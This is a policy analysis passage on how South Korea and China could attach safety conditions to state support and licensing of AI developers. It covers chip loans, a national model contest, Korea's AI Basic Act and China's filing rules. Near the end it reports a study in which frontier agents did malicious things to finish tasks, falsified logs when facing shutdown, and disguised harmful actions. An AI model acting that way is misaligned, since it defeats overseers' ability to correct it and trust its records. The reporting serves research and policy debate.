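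Licensing changes what happens if officials do nothing. Without it, an official who wants to stop a launch has to intervene and take the blame for lost growth. If a developer needs permission first, the model stays off the market until someone approves it. But by the time a model is ready for approval, the developer has already paid for the training, and the official is under pressure to approve it, much as a government is under pressure to protect houses already built on a flood plain. A ministry could avoid much of that pressure by requiring an approved testing plan before it supplies the chips or the grid connection, when the country would lose much less from a refusal.

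## South Korea and conditional support for AI developers

South Korea's science ministry buys AI chips and lends them to teams that build models, but stops lending them to teams that lose a competition. It also enforces the country's AI law, which sets safety duties for very large models. The ministry could lend chips only to developers that meet these duties. Its record since 2025 is a test of how far a modern developmental state will go in attaching safety conditions to its support.

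### Chips bought by the state

South Korea expects to import more than 260,000 GPUs, the graphics processors used to train and run most AI models, under a plan agreed with Nvidia. The government will take at least 50,000. Companies including Samsung Electronics, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and Naver Cloud will take the other 210,000, according to 안 (2026), in *과기정통부, 2차관 주재 긴급 점검회의*.

The state is buying about 35,000 of its 50,000 chips itself and getting the other 15,000 through a national computing centre. By mid-November 2026 it had secured about 21,000 and expected another 14,000 by early 2027, as 안 (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*. The ministry counts the chips it buys by their equivalent in Nvidia's B200. Private cloud companies install and run much of this hardware. In June 2026 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the Elice Group to supply 10,000 GPUs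 under a programme worth about 2 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to 최 (2026) in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*.

Park Chung Hee's government influenced almost all the capital a Korean firm could raise. Today's government will control about a fifth of the planned GPUs, and some companies that might want to borrow them will have their own. A start-up that cannot afford thousands of chips depends on the ministry far more than SK or Naver does, so threatening to withdraw government GPUs would put the least pressure on the largest groups.

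### A computing centre with mostly private owners

Construction of the national AI computing centre began in August 2026 at Haenam, on the south-west coast. It will cost 2.5 trillion won (about $1.8 billion) and should open in 2028, according to *'AI 고속도로' 깐다* (박, 2026). Its operator is a joint venture between the government, a public investment fund and a consortium led by Samsung SDS (서, 2026, *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽*), although Buzna calls the centre state-owned.

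The government had wanted more control. Its original 2025 tender gave public bodies 51% of the venture and let them require the private partners to buy out their stake later. No company bid, even when the ministry repeated the offer. The ministry then cut the public stake to below 30% and dropped the buy-out clause. Only the Samsung SDS consortium responded to the new tender, according to *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공* (안, 2026).

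The consortium includes Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT, which develop their own AI models. If the centre had to cut off a developer that had skipped a safety test, the ministry would be asking this of a company partly owned by that developer or its competitors. The centre will also need paying customers, and the ministry plans to help it find them in its first years. Officials could still write safety terms into developers' contracts for subsidised computing time, but they would have been in a stronger position to insist on this before they attracted an investor.

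### The national model competition

The clearest case of conditional support is a competition to build Korean "foundation models", large general-purpose models that other companies can adapt. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the start-up Upstage and the AI business of the games company NC. The ministry planned to eliminate teams at regular evaluations and give the remaining teams more computing power.

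In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud's model reused an image-processing component that Alibaba had trained, and the evaluators decided that this broke the requirement to develop the model independently. The ministry then let another start-up, Motif Technologies, join the three remaining teams.

It announced the results of the second evaluation on 18 August. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage went through, and Motif did not. In *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026), ministry officials explain how they scored the four teams:

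| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average score | Gap between highest and lowest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert assessment | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User assessment | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

No part of the score was set aside for safety. Experts may have considered safety in their part, but the ministry declined to publish the teams' detailed scores. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from an index of general ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 15 from tests by a government agency.

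A separate safety score worth ten points could have changed which team lost its chips, without any new law. A team with the top score in every part of the evaluation would have finished 11.4 points ahead of a team with the bottom score in every part. The actual gap between first and last was smaller because a different team led each part.

Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any Korean model (이, 2026, *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*), but the vice minister said that it did worse on usability (정, 2026, *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락*). The ministry was thus willing to drop a technically strong team for missing a different goal. But Motif was a small company and three others were ready to continue, so dropping it set the programme back much less than dropping an only champion would have.

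Some of the ministry's methods would suit safety tests. Before announcing the results, it asked Artificial Analysis to look into complaints that teams had tuned their models to the published benchmarks. Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The ministry also recruited members of the public to try the models. About 1,400 people applied. Officials drew 200 at random and checked them for conflicts of interest, and 185 completed the evaluation. Their scores counted for 10 points and did not change the outcome. Officials could recruit hospital security staff or bank fraud investigators to judge safety in the same way.

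The rules have been less stable than those for Park's trading companies, whose managers knew in advance how much they had to export. The ministry changed the format and criteria several times and by August was reconsidering the contest itself, according to *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* (유, 2026). The vice minister said he would settle the method for the third evaluation after consulting the three companies that would face it. Consultation can correct unrealistic tests, but it also lets the companies argue against any test they expect to fail, and nobody outside the industry has the same access.

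In October the ministry split the project in two. One branch will adapt the existing models for particular industries. The other will try to build a frontier model that outperforms the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, as 박 (2026) reports in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편*. This second goal makes safety more important, since the state would be paying for the kind of model its own law treats as potentially dangerous.

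### What Article 32 requires

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to one, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act promotes the industry, for example by providing for data and computing centres. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, meaning those used in sensitive fields such as healthcare, hiring and nuclear power.

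Article 32 covers the most powerful systems, whatever their use. As 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로*, a company responsible for such a system must take four steps:

1. **Assess the risks.** The company identifies and evaluates dangers during development and operation.
2. **Reduce them.** It takes measures against the dangers it has found.
3. **Monitor incidents.** It sets up a system to notice accidents and respond to them.
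4. **Report to the ministry.** It submits the results of this work to the science minister.

The ministry's draft rules of September 2025 added deadlines. A developer would submit its first results within three months of confirmation that the rules covered its system, then report every year. It would have one month to report a major change or a newly discovered risk, and seven days to report a serious incident, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The draft guidelines recommended practices such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

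None of the four steps requires a developer to get the ministry's approval before releasing a model. Under the draft deadlines, a developer could publish an open-weight model and submit its first safety results weeks later, when officials could no longer recall the copies. The results would still help officials with the developer's next model and with models that stay on its servers.

The company also does its own risk assessment. Article 32 gives officials a document to question, which is more than they had before, but they need to repeat some of the tests to check its accuracy. Their main resource for this is the AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute. According to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026), the AI Safety Institute was still building a national system for evaluating AI safety in October 2026.

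### Why it may cover few models

Article 32 covers a system only if it meets all three conditions. It must have been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total, it must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and there must be reason to fear that it could have a wide and serious impact on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

Requiring all three conditions exempts developers of large but harmless models, but it also exempts developers of small, dangerous ones. A large model might also stop being covered once newer models make its technology ordinary, even if millions of people still use it. The condition on impact is a matter of judgement, so a developer that wants to avoid the duties can argue that its model does not meet it. 김 sets out the conditions but names no model that meets all three. Unless the ministry identifies one, outsiders cannot tell whether Article 32 applies to anyone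 yet.

A rough calculation suggests that the state's own programme has not brought Korean teams near the threshold. The ministry promised the three surviving teams GPUs on the order of 1,000 for the second half of 2026. Suppose that each team gets 1,000 B200 chips. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at a precision often used for training, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. Over six months, or 1.58 × 10^7 seconds, this gives

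1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^7 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP,

about a seventh of the threshold. A team could go further with its own chips or by counting earlier training, but the loan alone would not be enough. Outside estimates put some American models above 10^26 FLOP, so foreign developers are more likely to meet this condition first.

The frontier project could change that. On the same assumptions, about 7,000 B200s would reach the threshold in six months, a third of what the government had already secured by November. The ministry would know about the training run before it began, because it would be supplying the chips. The draft guidelines allow developers to work out their training compute from hardware logs, and the cloud companies that run the state's chips could supply those logs too, so officials would not need to rely on the developer's word.

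### Delayed fines and a law under revision

The government is deferring fines under the AI Basic Act until at least January 2027. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, attributes the delay to complaints that companies had too little time to prepare. One member of parliament had proposed postponing the act's implementation until 2029. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply.

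The survey is better evidence of start-ups' confusion about the act than of its cost to them. They answered before the act took effect, and few could train a model large enough for Article 32 to apply. They had more reason to worry about the rules for high-impact systems, which can apply to a small company that sells hiring software. Companies object that the definition of "high-impact" is vague, that the paperwork is heavy and that a start-up without lawyers faces the same duties as a conglomerate. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that they were still asking for clearer criteria six months after the act took effect.

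Civil society groups think the act protects too little because its thresholds are narrow, its penalties are light and it emphasizes documents over the safety of the systems. Helen Lee gives the example of xAI's Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The act would require a label on such an image but would not protect the person in it, although separate laws punish sexual deepfakes. South Korea's human rights commission warned that unclear wording in the decree would leave loopholes.

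Both sides want clearer definitions, but they disagree about what should happen next. A grace period can help companies learn a new law, and it does little harm if everyone believes it will end. If the ministry extends it whenever companies say they are unready, companies will have less reason to prepare. Helen Lee recommends phasing in enforcement and raising the fines instead.

The changes so far mostly promote AI. Amendments in force since 21 July 2026 direct public bodies to give AI products priority consideration and provide help for people who have difficulty using AI. Another amendment, passed in October, requires government-funded projects to share their training data through a public site, AI Hub, according to *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (이, 2026). In August the government published national ethics principles, which include safety. An expert quoted in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding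 force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that nobody faces a sanction for ignoring them.

The ministry formed a group of about 50 people in March to work on a broader revision, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller group began turning their proposals into legal text in September, as 이 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*. This group is considering the original disputes as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It may write two versions of an article where the panels sharply disagree. The ministry planned to pursue the reform in the last quarter of 2026.

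Giving civil society its own panel departs from the classic developmental state, where business had nearly sole access to officials. The panel can put an objection into the draft, but officials and then parliament will decide which version to adopt.

Between 22 June and 3 August, members of parliament introduced nine bills of their own to amend the act, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. One, from ten members led by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Another, from twelve members led by Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Others would ease the labelling rules or extend the act's protection to workers whose managers use AI. All nine were still at the beginning of the legislative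 process in early August.

Kim Sung-won's bill would help fill the gap left by Article 32's three conditions by letting officials designate a dangerous model directly. It would also give them more discretion, so its value would depend on whether they had to publish their reasons and whether a developer could appeal.

On 6 November the presidential council that coordinates AI policy approved principles for future legislation. Under these principles, ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and rules for companies should clarify existing duties instead of adding to them. One reason, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (김, 2026), is that members of parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the entire previous four-year term. Companies would struggle to follow dozens of overlapping laws.

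The principles set different conditions for legislating quickly on industry and on safety. They allow a separate law where quick legislation would help competitiveness, such as for AI data centres. New safety legislation should come quickly once a threat to life, physical safety or basic rights has materialised and existing laws cannot deal with it. Industrial safety followed a similar pattern, with governments usually acting after people had been hurt. The council also set up a task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The task force has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan, and may recommend earlier action.

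### Officials who came from AI companies

The council's standing vice chairman, Ha Jung-woo, used to run Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center. He became the country's first presidential secretary for AI, ran unsuccessfully for parliament and took his present minister-level post in August 2026. He promised to "remove obstacles facing the industry" and named the data centre approval process as one of them (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, who is also a deputy prime minister, led LG AI Research before joining the government.

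Bae and Ha's experience helps them assess some questions better than most career officials could. Bae has managed people who train large models, so he can judge whether a test would take a team days or months. Ha saw problems with the model competition and asked publicly whether it still served its purpose.

The evidence on favouritism is mixed. Naver Cloud lost its place in the competition while Ha was working for the president, which suggests that Ha, a former employee, could not protect it or did not try. LG AI Research passed both evaluations while its former head ran the ministry that organised the contest. It may well have deserved to pass, since it produced more notable models in 2025 than any other developer in the country. But outsiders cannot check this because the ministry has not published each team's scores.

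Shared assumptions are a greater concern than personal favours. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier development so that safety measures could catch up, and several other AI leaders supported the idea. Bae replied that South Korea had no room to slow down. He argued that a country trying to catch up is in a different position from one already ahead, and that it should accelerate while fitting brakes that work (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*). His point about catching up is reasonable, because a pause by a Korean company would do little to reduce the risk from American and Chinese models. But his argument does not settle what he would do if a Korean model failed a safety test, since using the brakes would then mean slowing down.

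Bae's ministry has to make that decision about companies it funds. South Korea separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 2011, but it has not done so for AI. Combining the two roles has one advantage. The officials who know which developer is asking for more chips could attach safety terms immediately, while a separate regulator would first have to persuade the ministry. The disadvantage is that a failed safety test also embarrasses the officials who chose the developer.

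The ministry's draft budget for 2027 allocates 6.149 trillion won (about $4.3 billion) to AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won (about $19 million) to safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. In *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데*, 박 (2026) takes these figures from a member of parliament who obtained them from the ministry. The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in attention, because GPUs cost far more than evaluators. GPU servers account for 3.85 trillion won, but without them the ratio would still be about 84 to 1. Safety funding is also rising, by 36% in a year, and $19 million can pay for a capable team of testers. But the money must also cover work on deepfakes and ethics, and testers need to keep up with models whose development budget is growing much faster.

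### The state as a platform

The research note *From Developmental State to Platform State*, in *Asia Pacific Viewpoint*, argues that South Korea has moved beyond the model Amsden described. In its account, the state increasingly acts like the operator of a digital platform, providing computing power, data and technical standards that private companies use to build their products. The note's examples include the Data Dam, a public programme to collect data for training AI, and "regulatory sandboxes", which exempt companies from certain rules while they test a product.

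Much of what the government did in 2026 fits this description. The national computing centre will sell access to companies and universities. A government data-sharing system connects 848 public bodies and had nearly 55,000 datasets by October. The ministry planned to launch a free chatbot for every citizen by the end of the year. Officials want as many people as possible to use these services, whereas Park's officials gave cheap credit to selected firms.

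A public computing service could require a testing plan before a developer starts a large training run, just as an app store can require a security review before customers can download a developer's product. Because the condition would apply to every user, it would leave less room for political favours than case-by-case bargaining does.

A platform operator also has incentives not to impose conditions. If politicians judge the computing centre by how busy it is, its managers will be reluctant to turn anyone away. Regulatory sandboxes attract companies by relaxing rules, and developers that own enough chips can avoid the public service. The platform description also leaves out the model competition, in which the ministry selects a few companies, sets them targets and drops the losers, much as an older developmental state might have done. The ministry can exert the most pressure on an individual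 developer through this competition.

### How South Korea does on the four tests

| Test of a credible safety condition | What officials can do | What they had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a breach | Demand safety results and incident reports under Article 32 | Founded a safety institute, which is still building its evaluation system |
| Impose a costly sanction | Suspend a dangerous service, or write safety terms into the loan of chips | Deferred fines, and dropped teams for reasons other than safety |
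| Accept the cost to growth | Choose which developers to support and for how long | Replaced or dropped teams while keeping at least three in the competition |
| Let outsiders see | Publish test results and explain decisions | Published average competition scores but not those of each team |

Detection is the easiest weakness to repair. Because the ministry lends the chips, it could require each borrower to give the safety institute early access to its model. This would help with Korean teams below 10^26 FLOP, which Article 32 does not cover, but not with foreign developers that borrow no chips.

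The ministry can also withdraw a team's GPUs, a stronger sanction than the act's small fines. It values six months of GPUs at about 40 billion won ($28 million) for each team, more than 1,300 times the maximum fine. If a developer thought it had a 20% chance of being caught and losing the whole allocation, its expected loss would be about $5.6 million, enough to justify a substantial testing programme. The threat could be severe for Upstage but would be weaker for SK Telecom or LG, which can pay for other chips.

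The elimination of Naver Cloud, one of the country's leading developers, is the best evidence that officials will act against a powerful company. Officials removed it for breaking a rule about how it built its model, which is closer to a safety condition than a minimum benchmark score would be. But that rule, which required independence, served the project's central purpose of making South Korea less reliant on foreign AI, so enforcing it advanced the government's industrial goal. A safety rule might require officials to set that goal back. The penalty was also limited. Naver Cloud later won a role in supplying the state's GPUs, owns part of the national computing centre, and will receive some of the 210,000 chips going to private companies.

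Outsiders can also see only part of how the government applies its conditions. The ministry announced which teams it had dropped, gave reasons and answered journalists' questions, so other developers could learn from the decision. Under Article 32, developers send their safety results to the minister, whereas under the draft rules for high-impact systems, companies were to post the main points of their risk plans online. If the ministry does not publish the Article 32 results, competitors and the public will not know whether it accepted a poor report.

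South Korea therefore has most of the tools it needs to impose a credible safety condition, but little record of using them for that purpose. The ministry could start before the grace period ends by adding safety tests to the frontier project's selection criteria and withholding part of each team's computing power until the team completes them. These terms would be easiest to impose before the ministry has chosen a champion.

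## China and the uses of state power over AI firms

In China, a company must complete a filing with the internet regulator before it opens a chatbot to the public, whereas South Korea's AI law lets a developer release a model before officials have seen any safety results. Chinese officials can also shut down a service that breaks the rules, and Beijing has punished its largest technology companies at great cost to investors. It has used these powers mainly to control political speech, protect data and keep big firms obedient. There is much less evidence about how it would treat a frontier model that was dangerous for other reasons.

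### Why scholars dispute the label

The Communist Party's control over China's ministries fits poorly with the classic model of a developmental state. The ministries in Evans's model set their own aims, but the Party appoints China's senior officials, bank chiefs and heads of state-owned companies, and can overrule any of them for political reasons. It also has committees inside many private firms, so some contact between state and business goes through the Party.

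Provinces and cities also make much of the country's industrial policy, and they compete for companies. In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a combined 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) into Zhipu, a Beijing developer that now calls itself Z.ai. If a city had demanded slow safety checks in return, the company might have expanded elsewhere. The competition can also waste money. In July 2025, President Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

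DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, also departs from the older pattern. It grew out of a hedge fund, and no ministry had developed it as a national champion before its R1 model surprised observers worldwide in January 2025.

Local governments therefore have reasons to be lenient with developers, and a safety rule is likely to work only if the central leadership makes it a priority, as it did with smog reduction.

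### How the state speeds up AI

The central government tries to steer the local rush to build computing centres. Its 2022 plan, "East Data, West Computing", designated eight national computing hubs, several in inland provinces with spare land and cheap electricity. At the end of 2025 the industry ministry counted 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips each. It put the country's total AI computing power at more than 1.59 × 10^21 operations a second, equal on paper to about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Developers cannot use all of it for training, because the chips are spread across many sites and some local centres have struggled to find customers.

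Electricity is less of an obstacle in China than in the United States. China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, roughly 18 times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of that year. Wind and solar farms, which rarely run at full power, made up about four-fifths of this. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

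Chips are the main constraint. The state set up a semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in 2024, and in 2025 officials told operators of state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips. Cities also subsidise users. Shanghai, for example, set aside 600 million yuan ($84 million) for vouchers that companies can spend on computing time. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin describes the scarcity as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese developers still want better chips, and their engineers spend time adapting models to domestic ones.

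Some developers use smuggled chips and data centres abroad, according to the legal and policy site Just Security, and no Chinese ministry controls either source of computing power. A threat to withhold chips would therefore give Beijing less power over these developers than Seoul has over a start-up such as Upstage. Beijing's stronger threat is to stop a company from operating.

### What a company must do before it opens a chatbot

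The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the process:

1. **The company checks whether it has to file.** The duty covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any chatbot open to everyone.
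2. **It tests its training data and its model.** Staff take samples of both and compare them with a list of forbidden or harmful content.
3. **It submits the results.** The CAC's provincial branch reviews them and can question the model itself before it passes the application to Beijing.
4. **It displays its filing details.** Once the CAC has accepted the filing, the company must show users the model's name and number.

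A company that only connects its app to a model that has already been through this process takes the simpler step of registering with the local branch. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They completed 133 of those filings in September and October, or about two a day. The Chinese state can therefore check many AI products before launch.

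China's checks on AI mostly concern content. The standards committee TC260 set out the technical requirements in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others involve commercial misconduct or people's legal rights, including privacy. The list has no separate category for biological weapons or for a model that escapes human control.

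The pass marks also suit political content better than severe dangers. A company draws at least 300 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. In a chatbot that filters its answers and knows who its users are, officials can tolerate an occasional slip about politics. The same mark would be far too low for instructions on making a weapon. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get an answer with a probability of

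1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

American government testers have found weak safeguards against misuse in Chinese open-weight models. Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The testers work for a rival government, and downloading a model bypasses the filters that its developer adds to its own chatbot, but criminals can download the models too.

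The filing duty also applies to services, not to model weights. A developer that releases a model for download but offers no service to the public in mainland China appears to fall entirely outside the Interim Measures.

### Labels, ethics committees and a clause on AI

Since September 2025, Chinese companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, with one label that users can see and another in the file's metadata. Social media platforms check the metadata and mark content that appears to come from AI. The rules address fraud, impersonation and political rumours, and they make it easier for officials to trace where content came from.

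Rules for AI companions, chatbots that offer users continuing emotional contact, took effect in July 2026. The CAC and four other agencies conceded several points to industry in the final text, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The draft required a person to take over a conversation in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts. The final version replaced this with "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies were stricter about children, and banned virtual partners and family members for minors. They were therefore willing to close off part of a market to prevent a harm that has little to do with politics.

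Ethics review could reach frontier AI earlier than filing does, because it applies to research. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions told universities, institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before work begins. A draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that qualification. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. If a service centre did the first review, it may not do the second.

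The weak point is that the committee belongs to the organisation that wants the project to go ahead. Japan's NISA and South Korea's cable testers both failed when they relied too heavily on those they were checking. The rule for high-risk projects reduces this conflict of interest, but the standards for what reviewers should look for were still being prepared when the measures came out.

China's parliament added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. The article promises support for research and computing infrastructure, along with better ethical rules and risk monitoring. AI Safety in China describes it as mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers. A prosecutor or regulator could not use the article alone to stop a dangerous model.

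China still has no general AI law. Three groups of legal scholars have each drafted one, most recently a group from Nanjing University in April 2026. That month, two articles in state media argued that the conditions for a systematic law were not yet in place and that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

### The campaign against technology platforms

Between 2020 and 2022, Beijing cracked down on companies it had allowed to grow almost unchecked. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares worth about $34 billion, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulation in a speech ten days earlier.

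In April 2021 the market regulator fined Ma's other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its platforms. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 domestic sales, and the law allowed up to 10%. Alibaba's shares rose on the next trading day, which suggests that investors had feared something worse.

The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021. Within days, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi could not sign up new users for about 18 months. It left the New York exchange in 2022 and paid a fine of 8.03 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. Officials also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry, and limited children to about three hours of online games a week.

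Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value during these two years. The campaign contributed to the fall, as did pandemic lockdowns and the threat of delisting from American stock exchanges. Even so, few governments have accepted losses on that scale to discipline their most successful companies, and a Chinese AI developer cannot assume that its size or fame will protect it.

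The choice of targets is less encouraging for AI safety. Officials went after financial risk, abuse of market power, the transfer of sensitive data abroad, and business leaders who seemed to challenge the Party. Most of these threatened the state or its authority. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals in other countries would not threaten Beijing in the same way, and officials might give that harm much less weight against lost growth.

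The campaign ended when the economy weakened. In April 2022, with Shanghai under lockdown, the Party's Politburo promised to support the "healthy development" of platform companies. Didi returned to the app stores in January 2023. In February 2025, Xi met a group of entrepreneurs that included Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

An episode in the games industry shows how sensitive officials had become. In December 2023 the games regulator proposed limits on players' spending, and the two largest companies, Tencent and NetEase, lost about $80 billion in market value in a day. The official responsible lost his post within days, and in January the draft disappeared from the regulator's website. Other officials could easily have concluded that strict rules could endanger their own careers.

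The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains such swings in *High Wire* (2024). Power is concentrated at the top of the Chinese system, and lower officials try to anticipate what the leaders want. They tolerate risky conduct while the leaders favour growth. Once the leaders signal alarm, agencies compete to look tough, and they do more damage than anyone intended. Policy swings back when the leaders learn about the damage.

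If Zhang is right, Beijing can threaten developers severely but has trouble doing so consistently. Developers have to guess when the next campaign will start, and they may learn more from the leaders' speeches than from the rules. A credible safety condition would have to hold even when the economy is weak and no accident has happened recently.

### How loss of control reached the agenda

Since DeepSeek released R1, Chinese officials have promoted AI as an engine of growth while paying more attention to catastrophic risks and discussing them more concretely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes.

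TC260's safety frameworks show how the experts' concerns have changed. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second edition, issued in September 2025, reflects growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 published the third edition of its framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the CAC. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace and asks whether the speed and direction of its development will exceed what people can foresee and control. It also describes a leap in automated cyberattacks. The framework sorts risks into flaws in the models, dangers in how people use them and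 wider effects on society. It includes guidelines for developers and a long appendix on agents.

The framework is not legally binding, and its drafters call the promotion of innovation their "first priority". It may still gain practical force, as TC260's 2024 requirements for chatbots did. Those requirements began as a technical document without the force of law, but companies followed them because the CAC used them to judge filings. The framework doesn't commit officials to using it in the same way, but if they did, a developer would have to show that it had tested for loss of control before it could offer a service.

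Political leaders have begun to use similar language. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for better measures against loss of control. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion by China specialists, say this was his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically. They caution that it is unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, because "control" can also mean political control or cybersecurity. In September, the regulator warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology, according to AI Safety in China.

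Chinese researchers are studying how AI agents misbehave. In a study described by AI Safety in China, a team from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and state-owned China Mobile tested ten frontier models on tasks that an agent could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some falsified logs when they were at risk of being shut down. Better reasoning did not reduce the misbehavior. A team at Fudan University found that weaker agents mostly caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones sometimes disguised what they were doing.

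Officials can also draw on experts outside the companies. Concordia AI has joined the committee's working group on AI safety, so at least one organisation that does not sell AI models helps draft the standards. This is wider consultation than in the classic developmental state, but it still leaves out the people an accident would hurt.

### Lenient rules and growing concern

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang doubts that China's AI rules restrain developers much. She argues that foreign observers have paid too much attention to the rules' restrictive wording and too little to what they signal. By legislating early, Beijing signals to investors, courts and local officials that it supports the industry, and then enforces the rules gently. She thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but could leave regulators so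 far behind that accidents, or even disasters, follow.

The history of the Interim Measures supports her argument. The April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee that training data and generated content were true and accurate. The final text, issued three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted services not open to the public. Regulators also softened the rules on AI companions between the draft and the final version.

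Researchers at Carnegie and Concordia AI stress that experts and officials are growing more concerned. Their view can be reconciled with Zhang's, because Zhang is judging how much the rules burden companies, while they are mostly tracking what officials worry about. Officials can worry more each year and still keep the rules lenient. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and has kept its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks. A guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that officials have put AI safety up for discussion but "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it".

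Zhang's account of the law for frontier models fits the present evidence better. No published Chinese rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous hacking or biological abilities and wait for the results before releasing it. The Carnegie and Concordia researchers may better predict where the law is going, and a first requirement of that kind would be strong evidence for their view.

### What Concordia AI's monitor measures

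Concordia AI also tries to measure how dangerous the models are. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which follows 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each risk, Concordia runs one set of tests for dangerous abilities and another for safeguards, then combines the results into a risk index. A model's index can therefore rise when the model becomes more capable, even if its safeguards are as good as before.

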